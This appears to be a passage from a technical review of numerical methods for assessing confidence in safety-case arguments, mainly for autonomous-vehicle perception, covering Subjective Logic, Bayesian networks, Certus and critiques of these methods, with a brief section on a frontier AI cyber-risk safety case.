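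After retraining, evidence about the old version may no longer count. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to use such evidence when there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. An overall improvement might not be enough, as in the earlier example of adults and children.

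### Backup claims

The remaining doubt matters so much because the assessor has to assume something very bad if the main claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of new airliner models. Of these, 90% have at most one accident in ten million flights, and the other 10% have one in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000.

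Strigini proposes adding a weaker backup claim that should hold even if the main claim is false. If the evidence guaranteed that even the bad models had at most one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Safety analyses often contain material that could support a backup claim, and regulators like to see this material even though it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that backup claims of even modest safety can improve the bounds during early operation.

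The benefit depends on how confident the assessor can be in the backup claim once the main claim has failed. At 90% confidence, if the remaining possibility is one accident in 100 flights, the passenger's risk would be about one in 9,000. A backup claim for the pedestrian detector would be weak if it came from the same test images as the main claim, because a kind of pedestrian missing from those images could invalidate both. A radar-based guard would be a better source.

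Backup claims stop helping once the accident-free record alone rules out the same failure rates. After the airliners have flown far more than 10,000 flights without an accident, the highest believable failure rate is already below one in 10,000.

### What simulation adds

Simulation makes it much easier to run enough trials. A million simulated cars running at normal speed would cover three billion hours in about four months. Testers can also vary one condition at a time. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheaper computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and evaluates the answers correctly.

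Doubt about whether simulated results carry over to the road also limits how much confidence simulated tests can support. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the results carry over, and believes that if they don't, the detector could miss one pedestrian in 100. The assessor's bound on the miss rate then can't fall below 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, however many simulated trials the detector passes. Only evidence about the simulator or about real roads can lower the bound further.

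The 3/p rule also applies to that evidence. If a team recreates 3,000 real encounters in the simulator and the detector's response matches every time, the team can claim with 95% confidence that mismatches occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. This is not enough for the simulator to support a claim of one miss in a million, because mismatches could be far more common than misses. To support that claim directly, the team would need about three million matching pairs, and therefore as many real encounters as it would have needed without a simulator.

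Testers can learn more from such comparisons by choosing the conditions most likely to expose a bad simulator, such as glare or wet roads. Dong and colleagues consider simulation acceptable if its developers can justify its realism, it covers enough scenarios and at least some real tests confirm the results. Even then, the simulator can't show how often each scenario occurs on real roads. That information has to come from an operational profile based on observation.

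## How do numerical methods combine doubts across a whole argument?

A detector's test results support only one claim in the safety argument, however well testers analyse them. An approver also has to consider whether the requirements are right, whether the images represent the road and whether the radar works. Numerical methods assign a number to the doubt about each part and calculate what these numbers imply for the top claim.

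*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a scheme that many such methods share. The argument's author draws it as a tree-like diagram. An assessor gives a value to each item at the bottom, usually a piece of evidence, and chooses a rule at each step for calculating a claim's value from the values of the claims below it. Software then applies the rules from the bottom up until it reaches the top claim.

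The simplest rule is to multiply the confidence levels of the sub-claims. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the pedestrian detector's requirements claim, 80% sure of its data claim and 90% sure of its performance claim. Confidence in the top claim is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.68. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, proposes this rule for steps in which the sub-claims are independent and together guarantee the claim above. The result can never exceed the confidence in the weakest sub-claim.

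Real arguments often fail both conditions. The detector's three sub-claims do not guarantee the top claim, since none of them covers the brakes, and a kind of pedestrian missing from the data could make both the data claim and the performance claim false. With most methods, the assessor therefore has to supply extra settings that describe how well each step of the argument works.

### Bayesian networks

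A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the statements it depends on. These tables grow quickly as the number of those statements rises, so in 2012 Hobbs and Lloyd proposed a method that fills them in from a few settings.

As Diemert and Weber describe this method, the assessor first decides whether a claim needs all of its sub-claims ("noisy AND") or can be supported by any one of them ("noisy OR"). Each sub-claim gets a link weight, which for a noisy AND is how far belief in the parent claim drops if that sub-claim alone is false. Another setting, leakage, covers whatever the sub-claims leave out. For a noisy AND, it is the probability that the parent is false even though every sub-claim is true.

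This example uses only the data claim, at 0.80, and the performance claim, at 0.90. It assumes that the leakage is 0.05, that a false data claim cuts belief in the top claim by 60%, and that a false performance claim removes that belief completely.

| Data claim | Performance claim | Probability of this combination | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| False | True | 0.18 | 0.38 |
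| True | False | 0.08 | 0 |
| False | False | 0.02 | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives about 0.75. An assessor who thought that a false data claim should also remove all belief would get 0.68 from the same evidence. Someone therefore has to justify the 60%, which no test of the detector can measure.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) criticised earlier work with Bayesian networks on similar grounds, because researchers had not justified the formulas they used to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in what supports it. One response is to base the network on an engineering analysis. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses the system's hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace how smaller failures combine into larger ones, to build a network for particular pieces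 of evidence. This gives a reason for the network's structure, but the probabilities in its tables still need to be justified.

A single probability also doesn't show whether an assessor is unsure because the evidence conflicts or because there is none. An assessor may give a claim a probability of 0.5 after seeing equally strong evidence for and against it, or after seeing no evidence. In the first case, the assessor should find out why the existing tests disagree; in the second, the assessor should ask for a test.

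### Keeping ignorance separate

Dempster–Shafer theory solves this problem by letting an assessor leave some weight uncommitted. For example, the assessor might put 0.6 on a claim being true and 0.1 on its being false, and leave the remaining 0.3 uncommitted.

Few reviewers think in such numbers, so Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet ask for two judgements about each piece of evidence. According to Diemert and Weber, the reviewer decides how acceptable the evidence is, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and then rates their confidence in that decision, each on a five-point scale. A reviewer can therefore record that SMIRK's test report looks acceptable but that they aren't sure, because three human figures are too few.

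For each step of the argument, the assessor also sets what each sub-claim's truth would imply for the parent claim and, separately, what its falsity would imply. Two more settings cover the cases where all the sub-claims are true and where all are false. Separate settings for truth and falsity are useful because one can matter much more than the other. If the testers ran the wrong version of the detector, their report is worthless, but running the right version does little by itself to show that the car is safe.

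Dempster's original rule for combining opinions can give strange results when sources conflict. Suppose two experts assess why a detector missed a pedestrian. One puts 99% on glare and 1% on a software bug, and the other puts 99% on a dirty lens and 1% on the bug. The rule discards every combination in which they disagree and rescales what is left, so it assigns 100% to the bug, which both experts thought very unlikely.

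*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) summarises a defence of the rule by Audun Jøsang, who developed Subjective Logic. Jøsang argues that the rule suits cases where each source sets a constraint the answer must satisfy. If each expert really has ruled out the other's explanation, the bug is the only explanation left. In a safety argument, two reports usually offer fallible evidence about the same claim, so combining them requires a different rule.

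### From test counts to an opinion

Subjective Logic keeps the three-way division of Dempster–Shafer theory and adds rules for different situations. Much of the recent work on learned components uses it, partly because test counts convert directly into its values.

Its basic unit is the subjective opinion, which divides one unit of weight among belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. If a test produced *r* results in favour of a claim and *s* against it, then

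b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

*W* controls how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. A fourth number, the base rate *a*, is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability is *b* + *au*, so a base rate of 0.5 counts half of the uncertainty in the claim's favour.

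Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the formulas to a neural network that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise motorway construction sites. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The table compares the resulting opinion with those for two other cases. The first is a much smaller, invented test. The second comes from Herd and colleagues' work in the CUBICS study, where the only truck in the foggy night images went undetected.

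| Test | Found | Missed | Recall | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone detector | 2,334 | 106 | 95.7% | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Small test (invented) | 22 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Truck on a foggy night | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The first two tests have the same recall, but the smaller one leaves a hundred times as much uncertainty. In the third, an ordinary report would give a recall of 0% after a single miss, which wrongly implies that the detector never finds trucks in fog. The opinion remains mostly uncertain, with an expected probability of 33%.

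Every such opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the real detection rate is. Its two parameters are

α = r + aW

β = s + (1 − a)W

For the cone detector, these are 2,335 and 107. The curve is a narrow peak, with 95% of its area between about 94.8% and 96.4%. For the small test, 95% of the area lies between about 79% and 99%.

The choice of *W* matters most when data are scarce. Raising *W* from 2 to 10 would increase the small test's uncertainty from 8% to 30%, while the cone detector's would stay below 0.5%.

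### What the cone detector's opinion leaves out

The formula calculates uncertainty only from the number of cones, so it would still give 0.001 if all 2,440 were clean, upright and photographed at noon. Even with an uncertainty that low, the assessor would know very little about how the detector performs at a real construction site if nobody had tested it on fallen or dirty cones.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues recognise this and add more uncertainty by hand, for reasons such as not knowing enough about the quality of the dataset. They do not give a rule for choosing the amount, which can easily affect the result more than the test itself. Suppose an assessor keeps 80% of the belief and disbelief and moves the rest to uncertainty because of a judgement about the dataset. The opinion becomes about (0.765, 0.035, 0.201), which is as uncertain as if the test had used only eight cones, despite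 more than 2,400 observations. The judgement may well be right, but the safety argument should explain the reason for it, because the final figure now depends mainly on that judgement.

Herd and Burton tried to calculate the adjustment from other measurements. They trained a network on German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs, which tell an automated car to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470, a recall of 98%, which gave an opinion of 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. They then used trust discounting, which multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust in the measurement and moves the remainder to uncertainty.

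Their first discount was for calibration, how well the model's scores match actual outcomes. Calibration was good, so belief fell only to 0.971, but the lower end of the plausible range for recall fell from 95.6% to 94%. The second discount was for data coverage, the share of combinations of conditions, such as rain on a wet road at night, that appear in the dataset. They tried a series of values for coverage instead of measuring it. The lower end for recall was 91% at 99% coverage and only 70% at 90% coverage.

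Herd and Burton conclude that safety engineers should assume a recall of at most 94% instead of the measured 98%. Lowering the figure is sensible, but the size of the reduction is doubtful. They describe their ranges as 95% intervals, but for 470 successes and ten failures the Beta distribution gives a lower end of about 96.2%, not 95.6%. The discount for poor calibration is also hard to justify. They reason that a badly calibrated model may misclassify more images, but the recall test already counted every construction sign that the model got wrong.

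Coverage is a better reason for a discount, because it concerns situations the test could not reveal. But coverage measures only the combinations somebody listed. A pedestrian dataset could reach 100% coverage of weather, light and road surface and still contain no wheelchair users. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check how well discounted opinions reflect the real statistical uncertainty.

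### An opinion about what?

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach the cone detector's opinion to a claim about its performance, but the formula that turns counts into belief contains no performance target. According to the Beta distribution, the detector almost certainly finds at least 93% of cones. The probability that it finds at least 95% is about 93%, but for at least 96% it is only about 18%. A developer could write any of these three targets into the claim, and the belief would still be 0.956.

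An assessor has to compare the whole distribution with the target, because 0.956 estimates how often the detector finds a cone, not how likely the claim is to be true. Otherwise, a calculation could give the same confidence to a detector that almost certainly meets a lenient requirement as to one that almost certainly fails a strict one.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, observe that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, which target value would show that a component meets the requirement, and how much confidence the result justifies. They form separate opinions about the component's properties and about the evidence for them, then combine these to judge statements about the requirement. An assessor can therefore doubt a measurement without concluding that the component is bad.

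### Combining opinions

Herd and colleagues extend this approach to a whole argument in their 2026 semantics. They assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and treat each link in the GSN diagram as a calculation. The method relies mainly on three of these calculations.

The conjunction rule applies when a claim needs all of its sub-claims. If the opinions on the sub-claims contain no uncertainty, the belief in the claim is the product of the beliefs in the sub-claims. The disjunction rule applies when any one sub-claim is enough, as when either of two safety measures can control a hazard.

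Fusion combines several sources of evidence about the same claim. For independent sources, cumulative fusion has the same effect as adding their counts. For example, two separate tests that each found 22 cones and missed one count as a single test that found 44 and missed two. Belief rises from 0.88 to about 0.92, and uncertainty falls from 0.08 to about 0.04.

Conditional deduction handles the step from a premise to a conclusion. The assessor needs an opinion about the premise, one about the conclusion if the premise is true, and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. The last two express how good the reasoning is, so someone can believe a test report completely and still doubt what it proves. The calculation extends a basic law of probability, in which P is the premise and C the conclusion:

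P(C) = P(P) × P(C if P is true) + P(not P) × P(C if P is false)

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, demonstrate deduction with a construction-sign detector. The premise is that the camera works properly in the conditions its designers specified. They had no measurements to support this, so they translated the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into an opinion with an expected probability of 0.911. If the premise is true, a test in which the detector found 500 signs and missed ten gives an expected probability of 0.979 that the function works. If the premise is false, the function is safe only if something detects the problem and switches it off. They assumed that nothing was known about such a mechanism, so their opinion for this case was pure uncertainty.

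Counting the unknown case as 50% gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94, but Herd and colleagues report 0.98. Their opinion about the top claim has a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.092, so an expected probability of 0.98 means counting nearly all of the uncertainty in the claim's favour. In effect, this assumes that the function performs about as well with a faulty camera as with a working one. An assessor who knows nothing about that case has no reason to assume this. The lower end of their range, 89.6%, is more cautious, and they use it to draw attention to the remaining uncertainty.

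The 2026 semantics offers two ways to handle an assumption. For the pedestrian detector, the author could keep the condition "provided that the radar reports every pedestrian on a collision course" attached to every result up to the top claim, or the assessor could form an opinion about the radar and use deduction to remove the condition. If the condition is removed, the software has to mark the assumption as used, or the same doubt about the radar could lower the result again further up the argument.

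### A small argument from bottom to top

Herd and colleagues work through an argument whose top claim needs two sub-claims. The first has two lines of support, one of which has no evidence yet. The second is true if either of two safety measures works. For every step from a premise to a conclusion, they assign a belief of 0.95 that the conclusion follows and leave 0.05 uncertain. They also make the deliberately strict assumption that a conclusion is false whenever its premise is false.

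They then calculated the result for perfect evidence, where all three pieces have a belief of 1, and for mixed evidence, where the beliefs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Each entry gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

| Claim | Perfect evidence | Mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-claim, with one line of support empty | 0.91, 0.00, 0.09 | 0.82, 0.00, 0.18 |
| Second sub-claim, with two alternative measures | 0.95, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 |
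| Top claim | 0.86, 0.00, 0.14 | 0.74, 0.05, 0.21 |

Even when the three existing pieces of evidence are perfect, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because every step of reasoning adds a little doubt. To raise it, the author could find evidence for the line of support that has none, or give better reasons for the steps, for example in confidence arguments attached at GSN's assurance claim points.

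In the mixed case, the weakest piece of evidence has a disbelief of 0.3, but it concerns only one of the two alternative measures, so the disbelief in their parent claim is only 0.05. This is reasonable if the measures fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same camera, the calculated disbelief is too low because a camera fault could affect both.

### Dilution

In a larger argument, small doubts can add up to a large one. If a claim needs ten independent sub-claims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, then

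0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To reach 0.95 for the parent claim, the assessor would have to be about 99.5% sure of every sub-claim. Real safety cases contain hundreds of elements, so a calculation like this can give low confidence even when no reviewer can identify a serious problem.

If ten claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.60. If the claims could only be false together, through a single cause such as a corrupted dataset, the probability is 0.95. If no two of them could be false at once, it is 0.50. The individual figures are consistent with any value from 0.50 to 0.95, and 0.60 follows only if we assume independence.

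The result also depends on whether the missing 5% is disbelief or uncertainty. If it is disbelief, conjunction in Subjective Logic gives a belief of 0.60. If it is uncertainty with a base rate of 0.5, the same rule gives about 0.78, because it counts part of the uncertainty in the claims' favour. An assessor who has not looked for problems therefore gets a higher figure than one who has found some, which is fair only if someone looks for them later.

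Dilution can even penalise careful authors. Suppose one author supports the detector's data claim with a single sub-claim about the images, and another splits the same material into ten sub-claims on topics such as weather, labels and clothing. An assessor who gives 0.95 to every claim that looks well supported gets 0.95 for the first argument and 0.60 for the second, although the second is easier to check. To be consistent, the assessor should give each of the ten narrower claims a higher value, but people may not adjust their judgements that precisely.

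Diemert and colleagues report that when the developers of one Dempster–Shafer method multiplied fractions through an argument, they noticed such weakening in some places and unjustified strengthening in others. They switched to a different logic to avoid both.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion tends to err in the opposite direction. Suppose four engineers write reports on the cone detector's performance, but all four analyse the small test with 22 cones found and one missed. Cumulative fusion treats them as separate tests with a total of 88 found and four missed:

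| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Four reports, fused as if independent | 0.936 | 0.043 | 0.021 |

Belief has risen and uncertainty has fallen by three quarters, although nobody has tested another cone. With enough reports, the calculation would come close to the near-certainty that 2,440 trials gave for the real cone detector.

Subjective Logic has a separate rule for dependent sources, averaging fusion, which would leave the four identical opinions at 0.880, 0.040 and 0.080. The assessor has to know when to use it. In Subjective Logic, sources are independent if they rest on distinct bodies of information, which is easy to misjudge from report titles. SMIRK's developers could measure recall, robustness to noise and performance at different distances, and present these as three lines of support for the detector, even though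 all three would depend on the same three human figures.

Most real cases fall between full independence and complete overlap. Two test sets might contain different photographs from the same city, or two teams might test different cars with the same network. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often lack the independence that cumulative fusion and the logical rules require, for instance when several metrics rely on one dataset or model. They suggest representing the shared sources explicitly but leave the method for future work. Until such a method exists, an assessor can at least trace each piece of evidence to its data before choosing a rule.

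Learned components make this problem worse because one dataset often supports much of the argument. This overlap can make conjunction too pessimistic and fusion too optimistic in the same calculation, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Words instead of decimals

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) introduce a small programming language in which people describe their confidence with words such as "low", "high" and "certain". They think assessors should not have to choose between 0.93 and 0.94.

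Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range without sharp boundaries. In one illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fully count as "high", while values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 count only partly. Two assessors who disagree over whether a value is 0.70 or 0.75 can therefore agree on "high". In the 2025 version of Certus, the lowest level meant no confidence in the claim. By 2026, Certus had nine suggested levels, from "reject" for a claim that is surely false, through "uncertain" in the middle, to "certain". The newer scale can distinguish disbelief from ignorance, as Subjective Logic does.

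The author also writes the rule for each step, usually as a list of cases. Diemert and Weber demonstrate this on part of a safety argument for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One branch is meant to show that the function behaves well within its known scope, and the other that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second branch is at least "high", the parent claim gets the same level as the first. Otherwise it gets the lower of the two levels. In another step, confidence in a claim about the software cannot exceed "high", however good the code inspection was, because Diemert and Weber consider inspection alone insufficient for a higher level.

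A reviewer can read and dispute such a rule much more easily than a link weight of 0.6. Certus also accepts defeaters, and it first checks that the rules handle them sensibly. In the cruise control example, an answered defeater could raise confidence in a claim to "high" at most. Diemert and Weber reason that removing one doubt can raise confidence only to a limited extent when a claim has no other support.

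Authors who express confidence in words must still choose a rule for combining the levels. Suppose an assessor has "very high" confidence in the test report on the pedestrian detector but "low" confidence that its images represent real pedestrians. Certus has ready-made rules for common situations. One roughly averages the levels and, in the 2025 version, would give "medium". Another takes the minimum and would give "low". The minimum is better here because an excellent report cannot make up for unrepresentative images. An author could carelessly pick the average, but a reviewer would see the rule's name in the diagram.

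Diemert and Weber compared Certus with an earlier Bayesian-network calculation for the same cruise control argument, which had given 0.39. They judged this consistent with the Certus result, though perhaps low. To make the comparison, they converted the earlier numbers into words. They turned a belief of 0.6 into "medium", although 0.6 counts fully as "high" in their own illustration. The choice of which numbers each word covers can change the answer, just as the choice of a number can.

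Taking the minimum also avoids dilution, because ten sub-claims at "very high" give a parent claim at "very high". But it does this by ignoring the possibility that ten small doubts add up. The minimum is about right if the doubts share one cause and too optimistic if they are independent. The author still has to find out which is the case, and that depends on where the evidence came from.

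## Do the resulting numbers hold up, and are they worth the effort?

A calculation always gives some answer for the top claim, so an approver needs a reason to believe the answer is right. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA report 2016, journal article 2017), Graydon and Holloway looked for such reasons in 15 papers that proposed 12 techniques. Five techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers offered only a worked example with a plausible result.

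Researchers had tried only two of the techniques on people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate short arguments on a verbal scale. The technique's ratings typically differed from a student's by about one step, roughly as much as a student's own ratings differed when the student judged the same argument again. That is encouraging, but the researchers had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, and nobody knows whether the students were right. Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but opinions formed after a presentation are weak evidence of accuracy.

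### One worthless proof among twenty

Graydon and Holloway tried to make each technique fail. They first reproduced the published example, then changed the system or the evidence but kept the original rules and weights, so that nobody could blame a strange result on unusual settings.

One of their targets was a Dempster–Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which rates each claim for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, adding up to 1. The published example argues that the developers have dealt with every hazard, and the rating of that top claim is the plain average of the ratings for the individual hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave the system 21 hazards. A formal proof for each of the first 20 has a sufficiency of 0.80, and the evidence for the last comes to 0.815. The sufficiency of the top claim is then

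(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.80

Now suppose that somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that the proof says nothing about the real system. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, but the top claim hardly changes:

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.76

| Version of the argument | Hazards | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 21 | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
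| Proof for hazard 20 worthless | 21 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Service records contradict the claim about hazard 21 | 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Proof for hazard 20 worthless, hazards 1 to 19 merged into one | 3 | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. None of these versions would fail that test, although two have no good evidence about one hazard and another has evidence that a hazard occurs far too often. An analyst could use the reassuring total as an excuse not to investigate. Similarly, an author who argued separately for each of 21 kinds of pedestrian could have no evidence about wheelchair users and lose only a few hundredths from the total.

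The last row corrects figures from Graydon and Holloway, who give that version a sufficiency of 0.079 and an uncertainty of 0.868, and conclude that merging the hazards makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. They seem to have divided the sum of three ratings by 21 instead of by three. Dividing by three gives the figures in the table, which would be acceptable under the technique. A milder form of their objection still holds, because sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.555 when an author merely relabels the hazards.

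Other counterexamples are at least as odd. In a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues, cutting confidence that the hazard list is complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%. A pattern from the SERENE project describes the frequency of failures separately from their severity. It gave identical ratings to a system whose most frequent failure is harmless and one whose most frequent failure is catastrophic, even though the second is about a million times as risky. One question in Nair and colleagues' questionnaire is whether there is information on the engineers' competence, so the answer would be yes even if that information proved them incompetent.

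Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the 12 techniques. They could not test the other three, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the example for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method did not lend itself to a plausible variation. A counterexample shows that a technique can go badly wrong, but not how often it would in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be better than unaided judgement, and they want its proponents to show this with experiments or historical studies.

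### What the method designers answer

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer the counterexamples one by one. Their main defence is that in Assurance 2.0, people calculate confidence only after they have searched for defeaters and checked that the argument is logically sound. A claim whose proof is worthless would fail the logical check, so it would never be averaged with 20 others.

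They concede that their calculations are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. Protection against wrong premises therefore depends on the reviewers, who will reject the argument whatever the number if they notice the problem, but will probably rate the proof highly if they don't. The calculation can help only with claims that reviewers accept with reservations, and only if an assessor looks at the figures for individual claims.

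Their answer to the hazard-list example is stronger. They treat the completeness of the list as a condition of the whole step and multiply the combined confidence in the sub-claims by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives sensible results. If the combined confidence is 90%, an 85% chance that the list is complete gives 76.5% for the top claim, and a 0.1% chance gives 0.09%.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about relabelling. Suppose an average combines a claim at 95% with one at 50%, giving 72.5%. If an author splits the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. That is true if the pieces divide up one test campaign, so that each has less data. But if someone is 95% sure that a design eliminates ten hazards, they must be at least 95% sure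 that it eliminates any particular one. Giving the ten claims a combined weight of one half, the same as the original claim had, would bring the average back to 72.5%, but someone would then have to justify the weights.

They have also stopped recommending two of their earlier rules for general use, simple multiplication and adding up the doubts about the sub-claims. Both suffer badly from dilution, whatever the argument's structure. The new method starts from the reason the author split the claim. If the sub-claims cover separate concerns, it uses an average, and if they address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise.

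Certus is another attempt to avoid such problems. Diemert compared it with Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method and a Dempster–Shafer method by giving every piece of evidence the same rating and making the argument deeper or wider. In one Bayesian setting, five sub-claims at 0.9 produced a parent claim at 0.59, while in another, five at 0.5 produced 0.97. Certus always returned the rating that Diemert had put in, but its three ready-made rules take the minimum, the maximum or roughly the average, so they must do this whenever all the ratings are identical. The comparison confirms that the software works as designed but doesn't show that its answers are more accurate.

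Because the ratings were identical, the comparison also could not show whether good evidence hides bad evidence in the overall rating. On Certus's nine-level scale, a simple average of 20 sub-claims at "very high" and one at "very opposed", the second-lowest level, is still at least "high". An author can prevent this by choosing the minimum instead, but the approximate average is the default in the commercial software that includes Certus. Diemert applied Certus to 14 published argument fragments and kept the default in 59 of the 110 steps.

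Diemert also tried Certus on part of the safety argument for a prototype medical ventilator, with "high" as the level required for use. The first assessment fell below that level, so Diemert added imaginary evidence, such as a code inspection report, and made up the ratings and field data. The case study shows that people can apply Certus to an argument with over 160 elements, but not whether "high" was the right answer, because nobody knows how safe the ventilator described by this evidence would be.

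Graydon and Holloway's more basic objections remain. They found no trustworthy source for the input numbers, and few of the papers explained how to get from a result to a decision. Diemert's procedure for Certus partly addresses the second objection by having the team set the required level before it rates the evidence. This prevents anyone from choosing a threshold just below the result, but it doesn't determine what the level should be.

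### A trial on a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how hard it is to find the inputs. The team applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced general-purpose model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This depends on two sub-claims: that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even with its safeguards removed, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

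Some of the probabilities at the bottom of the argument concern future events. People often estimate these with a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer separately, read a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The team had language models play all the experts. An outsider can rerun this version and read the reasoning behind each estimate, which is rarely possible when the experts are a company's own staff.

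Repeatable estimates are not necessarily correct. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Models trained on much the same text may also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

The team then calculated confidence for a small fragment of the argument with seven components, using the two rules that Bloomfield and Rushby later stopped recommending for general use. To reach 95% for the whole fragment, each component needed about 99.3%:

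0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.993 when multiplying, and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993 when adding doubts

The team thought it would be very hard to reach such confidence in judgements about uncertain future outcomes, and expected a complete argument to be harder still. The newer rules would not automatically help, because every component of this fragment has to be true. The requirement would be lower if the author could support the same claim with a second, different line of argument. The author could also put the probability into the claim, for example by claiming at most a 1% chance that misuse causes damage above some amount. An assessor could be more confident in this weaker claim.

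The team still concluded that the process of calculating the numbers can improve a safety case. It recommends that challengers, including people from outside the company, look for flaws. It also proposes ranking doubts for investigation by how much each could lower confidence, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be confirmed, and how much work it would take to resolve. Rough numbers are good enough for this ranking because an estimate of 0.2 that should have been 0.3 will often leave the order unchanged, although the same error would make a 95% threshold meaningless. But the trial had no comparison team that looked for flaws without calculating confidence, so the improvement may have come entirely from the extra scrutiny.

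### How long would it take?

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that anyone could apply such techniques to a full-sized argument, and found no data on this. Diemert and Weber responded in 2026 with a model of the work involved. It counts the decisions an assessor has to make and multiplies them by an assumed time. The worst case means setting everything by hand. In the average case, software supplies default settings for four out of five steps. These are the results for an argument with about 350 elements:

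| Method | Worst-case decisions | Average-case decisions | Average-case hours | Hours spent rating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 | 11 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 | 11 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 | 22 |

Diemert and Weber assumed that each decision about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a step takes half a minute, which gives the hours in the last column. They chose these times by intuition and describe the hours as rough illustrations. They also designed Certus, the fastest method by these estimates.

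Its lead over the Bayesian method is too small to be meaningful. The Dempster–Shafer method takes nearly twice as long mainly because the assessor gives each piece of evidence two ratings, and the model allows five minutes per rating. But an assessor would read the test report only once. If both ratings together took five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to 15.

Certus requires by far the most decisions in the worst case, where an author writes a separate rule for every combination of the nine levels, though hardly anyone would do this. Diemert and Weber estimate that this worst case would take 270 hours, but the times they assume give about 94.

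The formula for counting claims is also wrong in general. The model treats an argument as a tree with *h* layers in which each claim has *n* sub-claims, and counts *n*<sup>*h*</sup> − 1 claims. A top claim with three sub-claims makes four claims, but the formula gives 3² − 1 = 8. The correct count is

(n<sup>h</sup> − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

which matches theirs only when *n* is 2. They use ten layers and an *n* of about 1.72, for which the correct count is about 313 claims instead of 226.

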